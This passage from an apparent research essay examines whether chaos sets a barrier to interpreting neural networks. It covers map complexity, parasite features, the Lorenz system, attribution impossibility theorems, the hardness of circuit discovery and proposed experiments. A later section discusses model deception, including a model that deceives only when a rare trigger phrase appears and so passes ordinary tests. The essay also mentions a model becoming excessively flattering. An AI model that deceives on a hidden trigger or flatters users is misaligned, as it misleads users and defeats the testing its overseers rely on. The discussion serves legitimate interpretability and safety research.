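The proof relies on each hidden state corresponding to only one input. A map built with perfect knowledge of the network can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's result after a swap, and select a hidden state that makes the network output that result. This means the map carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce the output.

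Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. With a nonlinear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the two-name test, although they can't do the task. In a small trained network, certain variables seemed to become harder to find in the third layer with linear maps, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. A conclusion about where a network keeps a variable can therefore depend on the choice of map.

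This is a serious problem for the claim that nonlinear methods escape the barrier. An explanation consists of an algorithm and the map that connects it to the network. If the map is as complicated as the network, the explanation is not short even when the algorithm is, and the second premise concerns only descriptions that people can use. Anyone who claims that a nonlinear method escapes the barrier therefore has to show that its map is much simpler than the computation the method explains.

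One remedy is to limit the map's complexity. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map passed the test almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned the task. A linear map came close to passing only once training had finished, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Simpler nonlinear maps also needed a partly trained model. So how complex a map must be to pass is probably more informative than whether some map passes. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to set the limit, and researchers never settled an older debate about how complex a probe should be.

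The other remedy is to test the map on new inputs. The nonlinear map scored perfectly on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when the researchers used different names for training and testing. A useful test therefore has to use content that the map could not have memorised, not just new sentences.

### Linear maps can fail too

Limiting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like a single working part.

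Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second controls the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −0.2) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.2), so both correctly take a singular verb.

The direction (1, 1) lies halfway between the two. Replacing the man's component along it with the woman's adds (1, 1) to his state, which gives (0, 0.8). The second number is now positive, so the verb becomes plural. The network never uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, but the swap makes gender seem to control it. The researchers call such a false connection a parasite feature.

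They then found one for gender and verbs in a real model, Pythia-1b, by rotating the hidden state and then applying a linear map to just two coordinates. They also tested a more plausible claim, that Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for carrying the one in addition. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find such a variable, but they seemed to find it with the slightly more flexible map.

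Further checks suggested that the carry signal was another parasite. When the researchers moved hidden states around in the two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement in number, a genuine feature, the two directions lined up. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change sums by amounts other than 10, and such changes are unrelated to carrying.

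Finally, they deleted both coordinates. The model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. This is good evidence that the model hardly needs the two original coordinates, although self-repair in later layers could have hidden some of the damage.

Both parasites worked on test inputs held back from training. Such tests can catch a map that has memorised its examples, but not a false connection that works equally well on every input. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the network uses the directions during normal operation, and whether the same method "finds" features the network almost certainly lacks.

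The curves used for steering are much less flexible than the maps in these examples. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a partly independent check. They searched for hidden states that would produce the natural output probabilities, without requiring the search to follow the curve they had fitted. For days of the week, the resulting paths matched the curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The search covered only 32 dimensions, all from the space where they had fitted the curve, so it could have missed very different hidden states that produce the same outputs.

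## Whether an unpredictable system can still be understood

A good explanation should predict something, such as what happens when a researcher swaps part of a hidden state. The argument's fourth premise is the much stronger claim that a description does not explain what it cannot predict. If that is true, chaos would limit understanding as well as forecasting. Edward Lorenz's model of a heated fluid, usually considered the discovery of chaos, is a good test case because its whole mechanism can be written as three equations.

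### Lorenz's three equations

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a simplified model of a layer of fluid heated from below. Warm fluid rises, cools and sinks again, so the fluid circulates. In the model, x is the strength and direction of the circulation, while y and z describe how temperature varies across the fluid:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = 28x − y − xz
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

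The model explains why the circulation can reverse. When the fluid moves too fast, warm fluid passes over the top and down the other side before it has cooled. Warm fluid is then sinking while cold fluid rises, which slows the circulation until it stops and starts again in the other direction.

But nobody can predict far in advance when the reversals will happen. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) gives the system's largest Lyapunov exponent as about 0.906 per unit of time, and by Lorenz's figures, a typical cycle lasts about 0.7 units. An error therefore grows a millionfold in about 22 cycles. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 11 cycles.

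Lorenz then recorded one number per cycle, the highest value z reached. Each maximum almost exactly determined the next, and the circulation reversed after any maximum above about 38.5. He pointed out that someone who had never seen the equations could use this pattern to make forecasts.

He also studied an idealised version of the pattern, in which M stands for the maximum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

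M(next) = 2M if M is below ½
M(next) = 2 − 2M if M is above ½

An error in M doubles every cycle, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 0.5 in nine cycles, which makes the forecast worthless. The long-run distribution is still easy to work out. Values between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, can only come from values between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.8. Those two ranges together are as wide as the range they lead to, so values that start evenly spread between 0 and 1 stay evenly spread. From almost any starting point, 20% of the maxima fall between 0.4 and 0.6 in the long run.

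Lorenz noted that turbulent fluids are irregular in their details but often regular in their statistics. Mouchet (2016) makes the general point in *Variations on chaos in physics* that stable laws of probability can hold even when no one can predict an individual case.

Forecasting a path, forecasting a distribution and explaining a mechanism are therefore three different tasks. We can use the equations to explain the reversals, but not to predict distant ones. Short forecasts are possible from the pattern in the maxima, which explains nothing about the fluid.

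### Whether explanation requires prediction

In a chapter on chaos theory in *Explanation*, Smith (2009) describes the assumption that a standard explanation uses facts someone could have used to predict the event beforehand. This assumption is close to the fourth premise. Other philosophers have argued that chaos theory offers a special kind of explanation. Smith disagrees, and thinks its mathematical models are new but explain things in the ordinary way.

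Lorenz's model satisfies the assumption that Smith describes. Suppose the circulation reverses in cycle 50. We can explain the reversal by the fact that z peaked at 40 in cycle 49, and anyone who had observed that peak could have predicted it. They couldn't have predicted it from cycle 1, but the explanation doesn't depend on that. So even if explanation requires prediction, a short-range prediction may be enough. Local methods do the equivalent in a network when they explain the state at layer 40 from the true state at layer 39.

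This kind of explanation gets longer with every step. To explain all 50 cycles, we need a record of every maximum, because we can't calculate the later ones accurately enough from the first. Chaos makes it hard to explain a long process briefly, which is a weaker limit than the one in the premise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) discusses the philosopher Stephen Kellert's view that chaos theory gives a qualitative understanding of a system, for example by predicting at which settings regular behaviour turns chaotic. The entry objects that scientists can also make rather precise predictions about some chaotic models, and that recognising a typical sign of chaos doesn't explain what causes the behaviour. The second objection applies to networks too. A researcher who measures a growth rate of 0.2 per layer can tell how quickly an approximate account will fail, but not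 why the model answered "Paris".

An explanation has to predict something, or it can't be tested. Testing matters especially for neural networks, because a flexible enough map between an algorithm and a network can make almost any algorithm appear to fit. But an explanation can pass a test by predicting the next few layers, the effect of an intervention, or how often a behaviour occurs, even if it can't predict the full hidden state 40 layers later.

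### What carries over from the weather

Most of the reasons the weather is hard to forecast don't apply to a network, although people who compare the two usually have that difficulty in mind.

| | Weather | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Known with gaps and errors | Stored in memory, to machine precision |
| Rules | Approximate equations | The program and its weights, in full |
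| Effect of observing | May disturb the system slightly | None, because reading a number only copies it |
| Repeating an event with one change | Possible only in a simulation | Possible in the network itself |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Estimated from simulations | Available from exact derivatives |
| Number of steps | Unlimited | Fixed by the number of layers |
| Description short enough for a person | Approximate | Approximate |

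Lorenz concluded that forecasting the distant future of the atmosphere is "impossible by any method, unless the present conditions are known exactly". In a network, those conditions are known exactly, so anyone with the weights can run it to see what it does with a particular input.

The atmosphere may also have a harder limit that a network lacks. According to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the 1963 model can be forecast as far ahead as desired if the initial error is small enough. Lorenz also described a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which forecasts fail within a finite time no matter how small the initial error is. This could happen if errors spread faster at smaller scales. Suppose an error takes an hour to spread from 1 km to 2 km and half an hour to spread from 500 m to 1 km, with the time halving at each smaller scale. However small the error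 is at first, it reaches 2 km in less than two hours. A transformer can't behave like this, because its output depends continuously on its hidden states and it has a finite number of layers.

The last row of the table is the same for both systems, because a description that a person can read still leaves an explanation error. According to the encyclopedia, however, making a nonlinear model slightly more accurate doesn't always improve its predictions. Under Lorenz's idealised rule, for example, if the true value of M is 0.2, the next three values are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. A guess of 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so its third forecast is exactly right. A closer guess of 0.24 gives 0.48, 0.96 and 0.08, so its third forecast is badly wrong. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder with a smaller explanation error might predict a model's output less well.

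Running the network also shows only how it responds to one prompt at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can check them all. People want an explanation largely because it might help them predict what the model will do with prompts that nobody has tried. This is prediction across inputs instead of layers, and a Lyapunov exponent is of little use for judging how hard it is.

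### The case for the premise

Munigety's study of simulated masses and springs, published in June 2026, contains the most direct argument for the fourth premise. Munigety points out that the Lorenz system has only three equations but is still unpredictable. By analogy, writing down the equations of a trained chaotic network doesn't show why a given input leads to a given output.

However, the trained networks may not have been chaotic. In a separate sweep of damping values, the largest Lyapunov exponent fell from 0.23 at the weakest damping to −0.028 at the strongest, crossing zero at a damping of 0.121. Munigety then trained networks on nine versions of a memory task, and their average damping after training was between 0.069 and 0.230. It was below the crossing point in six versions, three of them by at most 0.003, and above it in the other three. Training also changed the masses and springs,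 and Munigety reports no exponents for the trained networks.

Their answers were also easier to predict than the argument suggests. Each network received a stream of bits and had to return the one from a set number of steps before the end. With a delay of one step, the networks answered perfectly at a damping of 0.069, a value at which the sweep had found chaos. The rule "return the bit from one step before the end" therefore predicts every answer. With a delay of four steps, the equivalent rule predicts 97.5% of answers. These delays are short, so any chaos had little time to affect the answers, and the rule doesn't explain how the springs store a bit. But training rewards correct answers, which makes a trained network's outputs regular in a way that the path of the Lorenz system isn't.

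Another argument for the premise doesn't depend on chaos. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that networks will probably resist rational explanation even though researchers can measure everything inside them with perfect precision. It relies on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no calculation can find its result with less work than the process itself takes. The essay quotes Wolfram's view that a trained network may be such a process, in which case we can trace every step but can't say much more than that it "happens to work".

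Irreducibility and chaos are different properties. For example, repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and discarding the whole-number part is a chaotic process, because errors double at every step. But there is a simple shortcut to the result after 1,000 steps, which is to delete the first 1,000 digits after the point in the starting number's binary form. Conversely, a digital computer suppresses small electrical errors at every step, yet many of its programs have no known shortcut to their results.

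Irreducibility is a better basis for the fourth premise than chaos because it would remain even if we knew the network exactly. But Wolfram presents it as a likely reading of the evidence about machine learning, not as a theorem about trained networks. Even when no shortcut predicts a process's complete behaviour, one may predict particular facts about it. For example, Nettasinghe and Joseph used a model with only 32 dimensions to predict how the effects of small pushes varied across the layers of GPT-2.

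The newsletter essay also forecasts that engineers will make AI systems "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", so it allows for the possibility that people may be able to predict a system they can't explain. The fourth premise doesn't rule this out, but it does show that prediction and explanation can each be possible without the other.

### Settling for a coarse description

In their May 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that people can understand AI models at some level but doubt that they can do so part by part. They argue that researchers should start from large-scale patterns in a model's activity, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule and psychologists explain behaviour without measuring every neuron.

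Their argument rests on complexity, not on Lyapunov exponents, so it would also apply to a network in which every small difference shrank. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They reason that if such a short text could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

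This is a good objection to any short explanation of *everything* a model does. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can leave out most of the model. For example, two sentences are enough to explain why Lorenz's fluid reverses, although they are no substitute for the equations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's more serious worry is that short explanations leave out unusual cases, which are often the risky ones. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, in which researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components performed less well, so the explanation was evidently incomplete.

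A coarse description, such as a statistical one, can also be accurate about a model's ordinary behaviour and still miss unusual cases. If a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in a million, a tester would need about three million random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Finding such behaviour is one of the main reasons to study the mechanism instead.

Parts of the essay also count against the chaos argument. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that models often keep much of their overall behaviour when someone removes entire layers. That would be surprising if later layers greatly amplified every difference. They also recommend representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity for traits such as honesty and then strengthen or weaken them. If chaos made the effects of all such interventions unpredictable, this approach would fail too.

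In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers sceptics in general and doesn't mention Hendrycks and Hiscott or discuss chaos. Potts replies to the claim that interpretability is impossible by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand.

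Only part of this reply helps against the chaos argument. Determinism doesn't guarantee predictability, since the Lorenz system is deterministic too. People designed the architecture and the training procedure, but not the computation that training produced. The more useful point is that a network is closed, so a researcher can record its complete state and repeat an experiment without unknown outside influences, which biologists can rarely do.

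Potts admits that interpretability has yet to produce a clear success in AI safety. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it without analysing its internal mechanisms. If responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale testing in the near term. But Potts expects such tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise, and so would also invest in interpretability for the long term.

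### Stable and chaotic properties in the same system

Whether a coarse description is enough depends on which properties people want to know about, because one system can contain both predictable and unpredictable quantities. Wang tested this in June 2026 by training a small network to predict one step of an artificial system, then feeding its predictions back in for 90 steps. The system had four separate parts:

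- a number that never changes
- a number that shrinks to 75% of its size at each step
- an angle that turns at a steady rate
- an angle that doubles at each step, which makes it chaotic

Wang measured how long each prediction stayed within a given tolerance. Predictions of the chaotic part lasted only 3 to 10 steps, depending on the tolerance, while predictions of the shrinking part lasted all 90 steps at every tolerance. Predictions of the other two parts also lasted all 90 steps, except at the strictest tolerance, where they lasted about 40 to 90.

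This is because of how errors add up. Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.001. In the part of the network that shrinks errors, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 0.004. In a part that neither grows nor shrinks errors, the total is at most 0.09 after 90 steps. In the chaotic part, the total passes 0.06 after six steps and 1 after ten.

Wang also proves that if a quantity's true value never changes and a model alters it by at most η per step, then the model's error in that quantity after T steps is at most Tη, even if the rest of the system is chaotic. A description can therefore be completely wrong about the full state and still nearly right about one quantity in it.

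Wang built the artificial system with separate parts, but a language model has no labels showing which of its properties are stable. In a more complicated learned model of interacting objects, Wang found that one step shrank errors in 48 of 96 directions and enlarged them in the other 48. The properties that matter for safety could depend on either group of directions, or on both.

Deception is probably the most important example. Here it means that a model tries to make someone believe something the model represents as false. Whether deception behaves like a stable or a chaotic quantity depends partly on what we ask about it.

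An auditor may want to know how often a model deceives people across many conversations. That rate, like a climate average, could be stable even if individual cases are unpredictable. Checking whether a model is being deceptive now only requires reading a hidden state, so amplification in later layers doesn't matter. But predicting whether the model will begin to deceive a user a thousand tokens from now requires forecasting how the conversation will unfold, and the sensitivity of generated text to small changes could make a reliable forecast impossible.

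The evidence on amplification is indirect because the experiments by Storm, Farid, and Nettasinghe and Joseph didn't measure deception. Results for other properties may not apply to deception, since Liu's steering affected refusals but not medical errors in the same model. Most correct answers in Hu and colleagues' tests stayed correct after rewording, but the exceptions might matter most in a safety test.

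There is reason to expect *sustained* deception to be fairly stable. To maintain a false story through a long conversation, a model has to keep the same aim despite changes in wording and topic. This is an inference from what deception requires, not a measurement. It also doesn't cover a single lie in a borderline case, where a small change in the prompt could decide the outcome, as small input changes do near a classifier's decision boundary.

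A model could also deceive people only when a rare phrase appears in the prompt. Its behaviour would be extremely sensitive to that phrase but stable under almost every other change. The model might pass millions of ordinary tests, yet anyone who knew the phrase could easily predict what it would do. Finding the phrase would be difficult even if the network were not chaotic.

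## What would prove a barrier and what would refute one

The hidden trigger phrase shows that difficulty alone is not evidence that chaos sets a limit, and a mathematical limit needs a proof. Researchers have proved limits on other kinds of explanation, and their theorems are a useful standard for the argument from chaos.

### Four requirements

A proof that interpretability faces a barrier would have to specify

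- what counts as an adequate explanation
- which methods the proof covers
- which networks it covers, including trained ones
- a bound on accuracy or cost that none of those methods can beat on those networks

If the definition of an adequate explanation is too loose, a copy of the weights satisfies it. If the class of methods is too narrow, the result applies only to one tool. A theorem about random networks may not apply to the networks people use, and without a bound nobody can tell how serious the difficulty is.

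A positive Lyapunov exponent doesn't meet any of these requirements by itself. Suppose a network's hidden state is two numbers, and each layer applies the chaotic doubling rule described earlier to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per layer. But if the network outputs the second number, we can explain its output exactly at any depth by saying that it equals the second number in the initial state.

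A Lyapunov exponent doesn't determine which parts of a network's state an explanation has to get right, which methods could describe them, or how small the initial errors could be. It also applies only to the networks and inputs for which someone has measured it.

Chaos could still supply part of a theorem. Suppose we require a description of one hidden state to determine the state at every later layer to within a tolerance D, and we let the reader use the network to calculate the later states. If differences keep growing at rate λ in k directions, the number of distinguishable paths through L layers grows roughly as exp(kλL). A description of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B paths, so it needs at least about

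B = kλL / ln 2

bits, in addition to the bits that fix the first state to within D. With λ = 0.2 and 80 layers, each growing direction needs the 23 bits calculated earlier. If all 4,096 directions grew, the description of one token's state would need about 12 extra kilobytes, or several pages of text. With five growing directions, it would need only 115 extra bits, about as many as 14 letters take up.

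This sketch has the right form because it would hold for every method that describes the state once, without measuring it again. But the required description length grows only in proportion to depth, and the sketch applies only when the goal is to know the full state at every layer. Fernando and Guitchounts' results also suggest that a trained model may have few directions in which small errors grow.

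Some claims that "no method" can work don't meet the second requirement. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* concludes that no steering method can work at a layer where a small trained network fails to recover the right answer from the hidden state. That network has a single middle layer of 512 units. Its failure is a reason to doubt that the information is present, but a larger network or one trained on more data might recover it.

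### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output, such as how much an applicant's income contributed to a loan decision. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, which could be a set of other applicants or an all-black image. Both are *complete*, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. Both are also *linear*. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

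*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods can be useless for working out how a model's output responds to a change in a feature. For example, suppose two models each take one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model's output equals its input. The second model's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 at an input of 0.8, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at an input of 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both models, because both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline. But a small increase in the input from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

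The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, using only the attributions. Specificity is the user's chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then any decision rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and random guessing does equally well.

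The proof's two main assumptions are that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine the local behaviours with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

This result meets all four requirements, and chaos plays no part in it. Neither model in the example has a slope steeper than 1.5, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the slopes of all the models stay within a fixed limit. They also studied curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. These models have no layers, but for suitable baselines the sign of the attribution was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

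Tests on trained networks gave similar results. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

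The theorem's barrier applies to complete and linear methods, and a user can avoid it by choosing a different method. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

Sensitivity does matter in another of their theorems, about a user who simply runs the model many times. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε, and the output's slope never exceeds L. A steep enough model can confine its response to a narrow spike, about 2ε/L wide. If the user tries n random changes, the chance of detecting the response is

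1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a better than 90% chance if L = 1, while L = 100 requires about 575 runs for the same chance. If the slope grew by a factor of exp(0.2) at each of 80 layers, L would be about 9 million and the user would need about 51 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this simple test is close to the best possible in the worst case. Exponential amplification could therefore make the number of runs needed for this task grow exponentially with model depth, which is the third meaning of a "fundamental" limit.

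This result is closer to the argument from chaos than the attribution theorem is, but it limits only what can be learned about a model by running it, and interpretability researchers can examine its weights and activations. L is also the steepest slope over all inputs, and a trained network may be that steep for very few of them.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking features by importance. Suppose a dataset records people's height in both centimetres and inches. One model could rely on the centimetres column and another, equally accurate model on the inches column. A faithful ranking must change to reflect which column each model uses, a stable ranking must stay the same for both models, and a complete ranking must rank one column above the other. No ranking can meet all three requirements.

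The proof takes four lines and requires only the Rashomon property, which is that equally good models can differ in which features matter. It doesn't require depth or amplification, and the paper's examples include lasso regression, whose models are linear. Chaos in training might explain why two training runs produce different models, but the theorem applies whatever the reason.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

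A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually fix all the other components at constant values and check whether the output stays nearly the same. Smaller circuits are easier to understand, so researchers look for the smallest one that works. A network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ possible subsets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of this search are NP-hard or harder in multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers). An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of classic problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Many of the searches remain hard even when an approximate answer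 is enough.

This result covers every possible algorithm, a much wider class than the attribution theorems cover. Chaos again plays no part, because the difficulty comes from the number of combinations. Adolfi and colleagues found that this difficulty remains in shallow networks, whereas a barrier caused by errors growing from layer to layer should be mild there.

The difficulty does depend on what counts as an adequate circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Six components feed into an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

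- component 1 copies x₂
- components 2 and 3 both copy x₁
- components 4 and 5 both compute the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂
- component 6 is always 0

The output always equals x₂. Component 1 alone is a correct circuit. Components 1, 2 and 3 together are also a correct circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it, so a search that removes one component at a time would stop there. But components 2 and 3 cancel, so removing both leaves a working circuit. Components 2 and 4 form another correct circuit, which gives a quite different account of how the network works.

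The search becomes easy if we accept a circuit with at least one component it can't do without. Adolfi and colleagues' method finds such a circuit with a number of tests that grows only logarithmically with the network's size, so a network with a million components would take roughly 20 tests. But the circuit may contain far more components than it needs.

Practical searches for circuits use approximations, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites findings that the resulting circuit can depend heavily on how researchers measure performance and how much error they allow. A theorem about whether an adequate circuit exists therefore has to specify both.

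### Hard in the worst case and hard in practice

An NP-hardness proof shows that the search is hard for some networks, which may be artificial ones that encode difficult puzzles. Trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier. Similarly, delivery companies plan good routes every day even though finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

Hadad and colleagues' experiments are some evidence for this optimistic view. They removed components one at a time from small trained image networks, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit still matched the full network. In one version, they checked the match on sample inputs. In the other, they used verification software to prove that the outputs stayed close for *every* input in a small region around the samples.

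| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

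Small changes to the input broke most of the sampled circuits, but all of the proved circuits hold throughout the region, and they have at most about three more components on average. The fragility therefore came from the search method, though someone who had seen only the sampled circuits might have blamed the networks.

Hadad and colleagues also looked for a lower limit on circuit size. They searched for blocking sets, which are groups of components such that every working circuit must include at least one member of each group. If the blocking sets are {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}, for example, a circuit needs at least two components, such as B and D. Finding the smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is an NP-complete problem, but modern software often solves it quickly. In some runs, the circuit was the same size as this smallest selection, which proved that no smaller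 circuit existed.

These results don't yet extend to large language models, because verification software can't handle the most advanced networks. A proved circuit also identifies which components matter without explaining what they do. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are no easier to search than the worst cases, but the question is probably still open for large models.

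A hardness theorem also limits how well we can search for a circuit, not whether one exists. A researcher might find a good circuit by intuition, even if no algorithm could reliably find the smallest one. Premise 3 of the argument from chaos is stronger, because if it is true, there is no usable explanation to find.

### Opposed predictions

Even without a theorem, experiments can show which view fits trained networks better. The table gives each view's predictions, assuming that a method describes an early state once, without using the later ones.

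| What to measure | If chaos sets a barrier | If the limit lies in the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of explanation error per layer | Matches the network's measured exponent, whatever the method | Differs between methods |
| A tenfold more accurate description | Adds a fixed number of layers, such as 11.5 at λ = 0.2 | Can add many more |
| More layers with the same exponent | Makes the final state harder to predict | Makes little difference with a suitable method |
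| Direction of the errors | Growing directions soon dominate | Mostly damped directions |
| Halving the exponent through training | Doubles the prediction horizon | Has little effect on explanations |

The first prediction is harder to test than it looks. Suppose that 1% of an error lies in a direction that grows at 0.2 per layer, while the rest neither grows nor shrinks. The growing part takes about 23 layers to become as large as the rest. The error appears almost constant over the first ten layers but grows exponentially over 80. Two methods could therefore seem to have different growth rates only because one method's error takes longer to turn towards the growing direction. Researchers need to measure the rates over many layers and check whether they converge.

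In a 32-layer model, however, a 23-layer delay covers most of the network. Someone interpreting that model would benefit from the delay even if the error would eventually grow exponentially in a deeper model.

The existing evidence on depth mostly suggests that the limit lies in the methods. Nettasinghe and Joseph's linear predictions improved from the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* steered Pythia models of five sizes. The average effect was about 3.4 times larger at 6.9 billion parameters than at 160 million, and the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23. But larger models are also wider and more capable, and neither study kept the exponent constant. A fair test would vary only the number of layers.

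### A network with a known answer

Researchers could test interpretability methods on a network whose correct explanation is known in advance. In one possible design, some of the numbers in the hidden state would carry out a simple algorithm, such as keeping a running total of the input digits. The others would follow a rule whose growth rate λ the researchers can set. A fixed rotation would then mix all the numbers together to hide which part is which.

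The researcher gives this network to people who don't know the algorithm and asks them to find it with probes, sparse autoencoders and nonlinear methods. The researcher then repeats the test with λ set to −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Because the algorithm stays the same, any decline in accuracy must come from the extra sensitivity. Nonlinear methods would have to succeed on content they were not trained on, because a flexible enough map can appear to find almost any algorithm.

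A second setting controls how much of the chaotic part leaks into the running total. With no leak, a short and exact explanation exists at every value of λ. If every method still failed at high λ, chaos would make that explanation hard to find but would not rule it out. With a large leak, the answer depends on the chaotic part, and a short description of an early state can't predict the answer beyond the horizon. The experiment would show how much leakage the methods can tolerate, but not how much training produces in real models.

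Wang's artificial system with separate stable and chaotic parts is a useful starting point for the design, although Wang used it to test a network's forecasts, not interpretation methods.

### Training with a penalty on the exponent

If chaos makes networks hard to interpret, training a network to be less chaotic should make it easier to interpret. Panahi and colleagues have carried out part of this experiment on a tiny classifier. They trained it for 500 passes through the data, made two copies, and trained each for another 1,000 passes. One copy continued with ordinary training, while the other had additional penalties on expansion that doesn't affect the output and on changes to the original predictions. As described earlier, the penalised copy had far fewer points with more hidden expansion than at the decision boundary.

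Another penalty, meant to concentrate the *useful* expansion near the boundary, stayed at zero throughout, so it can't explain the difference. The remaining penalties also target where and in which directions expansion happens, so this experiment didn't simply reduce the overall exponent. According to Panahi and colleagues, many earlier studies have controlled similar kinds of sensitivity during training, usually to make networks more robust or better at handling new data.

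A version that tests interpretability could work as follows, again as a proposal. Train several copies of a small language model from the same starting weights, and add a penalty to the training objective of some of them:

total loss = task loss + β · max(0, λ)²

Here λ is the measured growth rate of a perturbation relative to the state, and β sets the penalty's strength. The researcher then trains the same kind of sparse autoencoder on every copy, inserts its reconstructions at an early layer, and measures the error at each later layer.

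Suppose the penalty cuts λ from 0.2 to 0.1. If chaos is responsible, a description with 1% error should last about 46 layers instead of 23. If it still lasts only about 23, something else limits it. However, the penalty might also simplify the network, for example by preventing it from learning some features. A third group of copies should therefore be trained with a different penalty that simplifies the network about as much without changing λ. All the copies also need to perform equally well, because a network that has learned less may be easier to explain for that reason alone.

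The researcher should measure expansion in both the hidden state and the output. Panahi and colleagues note that expansion in the hidden state that doesn't affect the output can start to affect it after a small change to the final weights. Penalizing only the output's sensitivity could leave this expansion in place, and it might reappear in the output when someone fine-tunes the model.

### Predicting one intervention in three ways

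The most direct test would use several methods to predict the effect of the same intervention at increasing depth. Nettasinghe and Joseph have done this for one linear method, which they recalculate for each prompt. They also found that adding dimensions to their linear model soon stopped helping much, so a model with few dimensions predicted almost as well as a larger one. But they scored the shape of the predicted effects across layers, and testing the horizon formula requires measuring the size of the error.

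The fuller comparison is a proposal. A researcher pushes a hidden state at layer 8 of a large model by an amount similar to a real explanation error. Three methods then predict the state after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 further layers:

- one fixed linear map that serves every prompt
- a local linear map calculated for each prompt before the push
- a nonlinear map trained on other prompts

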